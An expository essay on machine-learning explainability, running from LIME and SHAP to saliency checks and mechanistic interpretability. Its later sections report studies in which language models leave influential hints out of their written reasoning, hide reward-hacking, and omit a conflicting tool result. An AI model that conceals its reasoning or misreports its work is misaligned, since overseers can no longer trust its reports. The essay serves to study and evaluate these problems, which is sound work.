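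Average fidelity can also hide where the disagreements are. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% lower than the average. If a bank's rules match its network for only 77% of a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, but for 97% of everyone else, the overall figure is still 95%.

### Two Shapley values for one decision

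Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, a popular tool that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses them to divide a model's output among its n inputs. Let g(T) be the output one would expect from knowing only the inputs in a set T. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T)] / [n × C(n − 1, |T|)]

The sum runs over every set T that leaves out i, |T| is the number of inputs in T, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of such sets of that size. If the inputs become known one at a time, φᵢ is the average change when i becomes known, over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output.

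The formula leaves open how to treat the inputs not in T. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this matters with a model that outputs x₁. The other input, x₂, is always a copy of x₁, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The input to be explained is (1, 1). The marginal definition draws missing inputs from their usual distribution, ignoring the known ones, while the conditional definition takes the known ones into account.

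| Known inputs | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the marginal definition, learning x₁ raises the expected output by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and learning x₂ never changes it. So x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. Under the conditional definition, whichever input comes first raises the expected output by 0.5, and the other adds nothing. So each gets the average, (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

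Both calculations are correct. Suppose x₁ and x₂ record whether two credit agencies have a default on file, and the bank's network uses only x₁. Persuading the second agency to correct its file would not help the applicant, and the marginal values correctly show this. But anyone who saw only the second file could predict the refusal perfectly, and the conditional values reflect that.

Janzing and colleagues think the marginal definition is the right one for explaining a model, because a model's inputs cause its output and the aim is to learn what happens when someone changes them. Lundberg and Lee had proposed the conditional definition and used the marginal one as an approximation because it was easier to compute. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds another version, which also accounts for how the features cause one another in the real world. Supporters often cite a theorem that Shapley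 values are the only method with certain desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that the theorem means little because there are so many ways to apply the values, with such different results.

The marginal definition has its own weakness, because it tests the model on records that never occur, such as one with a default in one agency's file but not in its exact copy. LIME's altered records can be just as unrealistic. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites a demonstration that this makes both methods easy to manipulate. A dishonest lender could apply a biased rule to realistic applications and a harmless one to the unrealistic records generated for the explanation, and the explanations would not show the bias.

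### Whether an explanation must be wrong

Rudin objects more generally to post hoc explanations. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, she argues, it would be equal to the black box, and people could use it instead. So if a network has no simple equivalent, any simple model of it must be wrong on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a person who has been refused may not know whether the explanation is wrong in her case.

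This is a good argument against rules meant to replace a whole network, but a weaker one against explanations with a narrower scope. LIME's line describes only records near the applicant's own, so errors elsewhere don't count against it. She still needs to know how near a record must be for the line to apply.

Rudin also objects that a model fitted to another model's predictions can match them while relying on different inputs. As with the copied credit file, an input can help predict a model's output without affecting it. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, the tool US courts use to predict arrests, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, and if COMPAS uses them in a nonlinear way, a linear model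 could give race some weight to make up for its poor fit. She would rather call models fitted in this way "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The maps show which part of the picture mattered but not how the network used it. Someone who saw only the husky map might still find it convincing.

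Crook and colleagues accept that many explanations are incomplete but argue that this is often fine. If a map shows that a network relies on something irrelevant, such as a watermark, an engineer has found a fault and doesn't need a list of everything else that mattered. The extra detail in a complete account might make the fault harder to notice. They also think methods that use a network's internals can be more faithful than ones like LIME that only query it from outside.

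Their reply works better for finding faults than for ruling them out. A partial explanation can reveal that a network is biased, but as Crook and colleagues acknowledge, saliency maps pick out the most important features and could miss a smaller influence from a protected characteristic such as sex.

### Saliency maps from networks that know nothing

A partial explanation can be useful only if it depends on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so its saliency maps should change.

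Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, did change. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as the gradient passes back through ReLU neurons, produced almost the same maps as before. These maps, which people had liked partly because they looked so clean, also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a neural network.

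Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs of the values had changed, so pixels that had counted for "bird" could now count against it. In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess the labels of new images, yet some of their maps still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

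Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could explain some of these failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even a random network's map may highlight it and look much like the correct map. They built tasks where the correct map would be more distinctive. In one, each image put two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's Guided Backpropagation map highlighted the espresso, while a random network's highlighted both, so here the method did depend on the network. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a method that ignores the network is useless, but they doubt that the test can tell good methods from bad ones.

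The result also depends on how one compares the maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one common similarity score because a 2023 study found that it can stay deceptively high after randomisation. Smooth maps can have nearly the same values everywhere and still differ in which places they mark as most important. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a medical image network and found that one kind of map still scored 0.963 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. But only 10.9% of the most important tenth of the image was the same in both maps, and chance alone would give 10%.

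*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still recommends that researchers report at least one randomisation check, which seems right as a minimum. A map that passes depends on the network's weights, but it may still misrepresent what the network does with the pixels.

Tests of that stronger claim have problems too. One benchmark removes the pixels a method ranks as most important, retrains the network and measures how much accuracy it loses. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods did no better on this benchmark than a random ranking. Other tests remove pixels without retraining, but *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that their results depend on how large the removed pieces are and what replaces them. For example, a patch of solid grey may confuse a network only because the network has never seen one.

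### What attribution scores cannot reveal

An applicant mostly wants to know what to change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail completely at identifying this. The theorem covers every method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if it scores each feature separately when the model just adds up separate effects.

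Suppose two banks use networks that each add an income effect to other effects, and in both networks the effect of an income of 38,000 is 0.2 above its average. The two properties force the method to give income a score of 0.2 in both. But in one network the effect is still rising at 38,000, while in the other it peaked at 35,000 and is falling. A slightly higher income would help the applicant with one bank and hurt her with the other, and she cannot tell which from the score.

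Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen at any input if the class of models is flexible enough, as ordinary ReLU networks are. Whatever a network does near the applicant, another network can do the same there and behave differently elsewhere, so as to produce any score at all. Anyone trying to infer the local behaviour from the score therefore faces the limit

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

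Here sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of finding it absent when it is absent. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

Both quantities are worst cases over all the models allowed, so the theorem does not establish how often the methods fail on networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks for each. They used the methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

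The image test is harsh because it treats each pixel as a feature, and one pixel rarely matters much, though people normally read a saliency map by region. The results for tabular data are more worrying for a bank, since lenders are likely to use SHAP on that kind of data.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, which is to change the input and see what the network does. If the output cannot change faster than L times the input, then n random trials within a distance δ will detect a change of size ε with probability

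1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each trial has a 40% chance of success, so five trials give a 92% chance of at least one success. Searching ten features together takes about 20,000 trials, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features. But if an applicant could change two or three things, the bank can run her application again with one missed payment instead of two, and learn what to tell her without understanding the network any better.

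*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, scoring them one by one can fail even for very simple functions, while scoring them in groups can succeed. Some of the failures therefore come from giving every feature its own score.

### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

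The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. One measure, feature agreement, is the share of top-k features that two methods have in common. If two top-five lists have three features in common, the feature agreement is 0.6. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts only features in the same position on both lists.

On the COMPAS data, feature agreement was fairly high, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree, because the data have only seven features and any two lists of five must share at least three. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. On news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1.

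The highest and lowest agreement between methods both occurred on images. LIME and SHAP ranked patches of an image similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for several noisy copies of an image, showed almost no agreement in how they ranked individual pixels, with a correlation of 0.001.

Much of this disagreement may arise because the methods measure different things. For the applicant with four missed payments, the plain gradient is 0 and Integrated Gradients gives 0.6, and both are correct. But users may not know what each method measures. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

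Later studies have found problems within single methods too. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scored the stability of explanations for a network trained on US census data. LIME scored 17.8 out of 100 and SHAP 13.5, where scores below 50 mean high instability. DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline back through the network, scored 85.0. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* found, on the same kind of data, that the scores in LIME's explanations changed when the researchers represented the numerical columns differently. The fit of LIME's linear model stayed almost constant, so a user who checked only the fit would not have noticed the change.

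*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared how explanations and models respond when a feature changes, across pairs of models that predict about equally well. In about 14% of the cases where the test applied, LIME and SHAP did not capture the direction of the change. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models that agree on their predictions can get different explanations depending on their type. The different explanations could all be accurate, since models can reach the same answer in different ways, but the bank cannot treat one model's explanation as the reason an applicant is a bad risk.

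*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree about them. This may make the explanations easier to use, but training could increase agreement without making any of them more faithful to the network.

### Whether explanations help people

A faithful explanation may still be of little use to its reader. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal asked people to predict a model's outputs before and after they saw explanations of other cases. They tested five methods on tabular data and text, and rarely found a clear benefit. LIME helped people predict the model's outputs on tabular data. A method that compares each case with typical examples helped them predict how changing the input would affect the output.

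Catching errors seems to be harder. In another 2020 study, Adebayo and other colleagues gave participants image classifiers, some with deliberate defects, and asked them to judge whether each was good enough to use. Participants saw the models' predictions and saliency maps but relied mainly on the predictions. The maps did little to help them spot the defective models.

Krishna and colleagues cite similar evidence about experts. In one study, data scientists did not understand common interpretability tools well and could not use them effectively to find faults. Another study asked whether misleading explanations could persuade domain experts to deploy a racially biased model. Simple models can fall short as post hoc methods do, since the one Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested did not help people correct mistakes either.

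*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* describes a 2022 benchmark on chest X-rays in which all seven saliency methods tested were significantly worse than radiologists at marking the signs of disease. A map that differs from the radiologists' marks may still be faithful, because the network may have used something else in the image. But a doctor cannot tell from the map alone whether the network or the explanation is at fault.

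### What language models write about their reasoning

A language model can explain its answers in words. Reasoning models write a *chain of thought*, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. This explanation requires no extra tool, and anyone can read it. Unlike LIME's linear model, the text can also be part of the computation, because the model uses its earlier tokens as input when it produces later ones.

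*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and co-authors cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The model's answer depended heavily on that reasoning on some tasks and much less on others.

In 2025, Chen and co-authors at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's apparent preference for one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Rewarding correct answers during training raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. In tests where reinforcement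 learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open models from nine families, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another that someone had obtained it through unauthorised access to the answer key. The study counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning in these cases acknowledged relying on the hint, and found that it did in 69.7% of them.

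The table shows this rate for five of the models, along with a rougher count of how often keywords from the hint appeared in the reasoning and in the final answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Acknowledged relying on the hint | Keywords in the reasoning | Keywords in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
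| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

A person who reads only the final answer may therefore learn nothing about a hint that the reasoning discusses openly. Young interprets this as models suppressing the information. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt asked them to select one answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons.

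DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition matters because, for the hint about the professor, 53.9% of the explanations acknowledged relying on it by the judge's definition, but 97.3% did when any passing mention also counted. In a passing mention, a model might write that the professor favours B but argue for B on other grounds, without saying that the professor's view changed its answer.

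Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint's content, since any change to a prompt can change a close decision. In those cases the model had nothing to acknowledge, so the measured rates could be somewhat too low. Model size explained little of the difference between models. Two models with 32 billion weights scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

The subject of the hint seems to matter more. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A monitor looking for misconduct might therefore learn more from the reasoning than these averages suggest, while an applicant asking whether some ordinary factor influenced the decision to refuse her might learn less.

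The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases where a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot be the real reason for the answer. Models trained to reason contradicted themselves in this way less than others, but still did so.

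Bowen Baker and co-authors have argued that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it is not fully faithful, as long as it tends to reveal the behaviour a monitor is looking for. This is a much weaker requirement than explaining how the model works. A bank could likewise use the reasoning as a source of claims to test. If its chatbot writes that it refused an applicant because of two missed payments, the bank can remove the payments from her record and ask again. If the chatbot still refuses her, the missed payments do not fully explain the refusal, and the bank will have to find the rest of the explanation another way.

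## What can be reverse-engineered from a trained network

The bank can learn whether the missed payments mattered by removing them and asking its chatbot again, but this doesn't show how the model used them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find that out by examining the model's computation, so it is the hardest test of premise 4. Researchers have recovered nearly all of the computation in one very small network.

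### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, counting starts again at 0 after 112, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. After about 10,000 passes through this data, it also got nearly all the other sums right.

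Its method is not one that people learn at school. The network turns each number into an angle, which suits the task because angles also start again after a full turn. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the embedding stores the sine and cosine of that angle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers using standard identities from trigonometry:

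cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

One of the network's frequencies is 14, so each unit is a turn of 14 × 360/113, or about 44.6 degrees. Ignoring full turns, 100 lies at 140.2 degrees and 50 at 70.1, which add up to 210.3. The number 37 also lies at 210.3 degrees, so it scores 1. But 45 lies at 207.1 degrees and scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to separate the two answers reliably. The network widens the gap by adding up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only about 1.4.

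The waves are easy to see in the weights and activations, but ablation provides better evidence that the network depends on them. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the parts of the output that the explanation left out were slightly harmful. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each used a single frequency, the loss rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change.

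This is a counterexample to the general form of premise 4. Training scored only the network's answers, with the usual penalty on large weights, yet people could still work out the unfamiliar algorithm it had learned.

Decoding the network also helped to explain grokking, the sudden success on new examples long after memorisation. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage of training when restricted to the five frequencies it ended up using. The wave-based method began to form after about 1,400 passes, but tests of behaviour showed no progress until about 9,400, when the error on new sums started to fall as the network was losing its memorised answers. The measurement required knowing the five frequencies, which came from the finished network.

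Researchers had more trouble with multiplication. Networks learned it just as well, but their weights seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a more complicated algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent complexity to the analysis. Multiplying powers of the same number is the same as adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent and looked for waves again, they found only a few frequencies, as they had for addition. A network can therefore look opaque simply because people are describing it in the wrong terms.

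Neural networks can learn even a task as simple as addition in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms. An explanation of one network may therefore not apply to another that gives the same answers.

### A dictionary for activations

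Modular addition has a compact mathematical description, and Nanda and colleagues knew enough mathematics to recognise it. Nobody has a similar description of English. Researchers who study language models first have to decide which parts to look at. Many chose to study the features found by sparse autoencoders rather than neurons, because of superposition.

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x, such as the residual stream at one token, and computes

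f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f is much longer than x, often dozens of times longer. Each of its entries records how strongly one feature is present, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training lowers

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate copy of x, and the second rewards using few features.

The toy model of superposition shows why the second term is necessary. Its three directions add up to zero, so a vector that contains only the first feature equals both 1 × d₁ and 2 × d₁ + 1 × d₂ + 1 × d₃. Both descriptions reproduce the vector exactly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training pushes toward the first, which uses only the feature that is present. Other versions keep the k strongest features and set the rest to zero.

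The method needs no labels, and it has found directions for things as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge. But the copy is never exact, and the errors worsen the model's predictions. Researchers measure this effect by replacing x with x̂ and letting the model continue. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a single layer of GPT-4 was replaced by the copy from an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as it would have after 10% of its training. An autoencoder can therefore capture most of the variation in a layer and still lose much of what the later layers use.

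The features also depend on the autoencoder. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from a Llama model, changing only the random starting weights, and found that about 30% of the features were shared. Barez and colleagues list other failures, including features that never fire, duplicates, splitting and absorption. In splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one feature, such as "missed payment", with separate ones for rent, credit cards and phone bills. In absorption, the general feature remains but no longer fires for phone bills, because a narrower one fires instead. An engineer who monitored only the general feature would miss those cases and see no sign of a problem.

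### Random networks and simple probes

Researchers usually judge autoencoder features, as they do neurons, by how well automatic descriptions fit them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this procedure much as others had tested saliency maps. They trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A random copy has learned nothing, so its features should be much harder to describe.

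In many settings, features from the trained network were not clearly easier to describe than features from a random one. For the largest model, the description scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to about chance only in a separate control, which kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared. The overlap is likely because text is sparse, in that any given word is rare, and a random network preserves this structure. A feature that fires on the word "mortgage" is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about mortgages.

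However, features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while most features in random models responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues also note that in earlier work on chess, autoencoders clearly separated trained from random networks. The features of a trained model may well be real, but a high average score is not evidence that they are.

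A second check is to compare autoencoders with a much simpler tool, the linear probe. A probe detects one concept, chosen in advance, using a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and co-authors tested both under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels. Autoencoder features sometimes did better on individual datasets but gave no consistent advantage.

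Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar disappointment in March 2025 after trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe did this almost perfectly, even for unfamiliar kinds of request, but classifiers that used a few sparse autoencoder features did worse on those. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority and announced later that year that it would choose projects by their measurable progress on practical safety problems.

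The comparison is slightly unfair, because a probe can find only what someone has already thought to label. A bank that wants to know whether its network represents an applicant's age should start with a probe, but autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Researchers are still developing autoencoders. For example, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a new variant from its fellows programme.

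### Tracing one answer through a replacement model

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from one to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed this with a *transcoder*. It predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few features at a time, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the activation it is given. In their version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one, which shortens the chains of features that people have to follow.

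A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLP layers. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. Even so, the replacement disagrees with the original too often to be a safe basis for explaining it.

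Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate version for each prompt. They add back the imitation's errors as fixed numbers and hold the attention patterns at the values they had in the original, along with the normalisation steps. The output then matches the original exactly, and the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

contribution = activation of the first feature × weight between the two

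If a "missed payments" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a "refusal" feature is 0.4, it contributes 0.8 to that feature. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as arrows from the prompt to the answer.

In one example, the model was given the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, N, and completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the last three words. Each path goes through features for writing that word's first letter in the right position, then to a feature for writing "DAG". Other features detect that the text is in the middle of an acronym.

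The word "National" hardly appears in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mattered by influencing which words the attention heads drew information from, but the method cannot show this because it holds attention fixed. An attribution graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why. It also doesn't explain the errors that the researchers added back.

Graphs are also large, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Removing the least important parts cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and makes the graph explain 20% less of the behaviour, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The method gives a satisfying insight for only about 25% of prompts, according to *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on it from Knowledge Atlas.

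Because a graph describes an imitation of the model, the researchers tested it on the original by strengthening or suppressing features there. Other features and the output generally changed as the graph predicted, with some deviations. Intervening on an intermediate step might reveal whether the transcoder had replaced a chain of steps with a shortcut, which an exact match between the imitation and the original on one prompt would not.

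### Taking the weights apart

Autoencoders and transcoders both add a second network, whose parts need not correspond to anything in the first. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at Goodfire, decompose the original weights instead. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

Wx ≈ Σ U_c (V_c · x)

Each piece reads one direction V_c from its input and writes one direction U_c to its output. If an input has no component along V_c, the piece contributes nothing. A matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

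There are countless ways to split a matrix like this. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one in which each token needs as few pieces as possible and the rest can be removed, in any combination, without changing the output. Suppose two pieces have large but opposite effects on a loan decision. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would count both as unneeded, although removing only one could turn a refusal into an approval. During training, a search program therefore tries to find the combination of removals that changes the output most.

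They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and 205 of them were needed for a typical token. The table shows how well the model predicted text when it ran on the pieces alone. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Pieces used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
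|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row is the most comparable to an explanation because it leaves out everything the method labels unnecessary. Its 12% share is better than it looks because it applies to all the decomposed layers at once, whereas GPT-4 fell to 10% after a single layer was replaced. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that this comparison is fair only if both models made similarly efficient use of their training. Their method also outperformed transcoders when each used its standard training objective, but not when both used the same objective.

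After 20 steps, the search for damaging removals found combinations that changed the predictions moderately (a divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no change). After 160 steps, the divergence was 25, so some of the supposedly unneeded pieces still mattered together. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a good decomposition has to survive every such attack, but it is unclear how strong an attack it should survive.

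Unlike transcoders, the method also accounts for attention. Many pieces span several attention heads, so researchers who studied one head at a time would have seen only fragments of a computation. The pieces are also parts of the model's actual weights, so people can edit them. In a small demonstration, the researchers rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts words for emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected. Nobody has shown that this works on a model close to the size of commercial ones.

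### Turning activations into words

Another group of tools gives up on explaining the steps and tries only to read what a model represents at a given moment. The J-lens, the tool that Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the residual stream h affects the final stream, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

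J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

They then score every token in the vocabulary with

softmax(W_U · norm(Jh))

where W_U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final stream into predictions. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies W_U directly, which works poorly in early layers.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. At a token inside the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The output contained nothing about the calculation. Interventions suggest that the representations the lens detects affect what the model says. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer". They replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, and the model reported rugby.

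The part of an activation that the lens can read never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations, but it was far more important than the rest for what the model could report. The researchers split each concept's vector into a readable part and a remainder. Swapping the readable part pushed the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The rest of the activation still matters, since the model could parse text and answer many simple questions with the readable part suppressed. The lens also shows almost nothing in the first third of the layers, and it gives only a list of single tokens, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear without any indication of how they relate.

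Outside evidence is limited so far. Neel Nanda's commentary, one of the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), includes a replication of some of the findings on an open model. A forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports a failure to replicate on a much older and smaller model. Both results could be right, because the original researchers do not know whether small models have this structure.

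In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe activations in full sentences. A second model reconstructs the activation from the description. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards them for accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions recovered 60–80% of the variation in activations.

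Many statements in the descriptions produced by natural language autoencoders are false. Given a passage on Korean history, a description might name a book that the passage never mentions. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, claims about a text's theme were accurate 64% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, but claims about details only 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, especially those that recur over several tokens.

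*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tested whether accurate reconstruction requires true descriptions. Before the main training, the two models are normally trained on Claude-written summaries of texts. The experiment used deliberately false summaries instead, on a smaller open model. The resulting system recovered 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for the normal version, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The normal version was not much better on this model, with 92.4% of its claims implausible. One explanation for the similar reconstruction scores is that nearly all the descriptions, true or false, end by quoting the last token correctly, and the second model may need little else. The reconstruction score is therefore very weak evidence that a description is true, and a surprising description needs confirmation from another source.

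### Questions that behaviour could not settle

Despite these faults, the tools have answered some questions about commercial models that outside tests could not. The clearest case is a bug in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language for no obvious reason. Descriptions of the model's activations kept mentioning that language well before the reply, and often before any hint of it in the message. This suggested that training had taught the model to guess a user's native language. Researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language. The faulty data are convincing evidence because their existence does not depend on the descriptions being reliable.

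In another case, the researchers gave the same model a calculation whose correct answer was 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Judging by its output, it could have been hiding the tool's result or simply not using it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and they mentioned deception only at the token where it wrote the answer. An attribution graph also supported the early calculation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed the tool's result at the end. Two quite different methods therefore pointed to a cached answer rather than a plan to deceive, although the model still failed to report the discrepancy.

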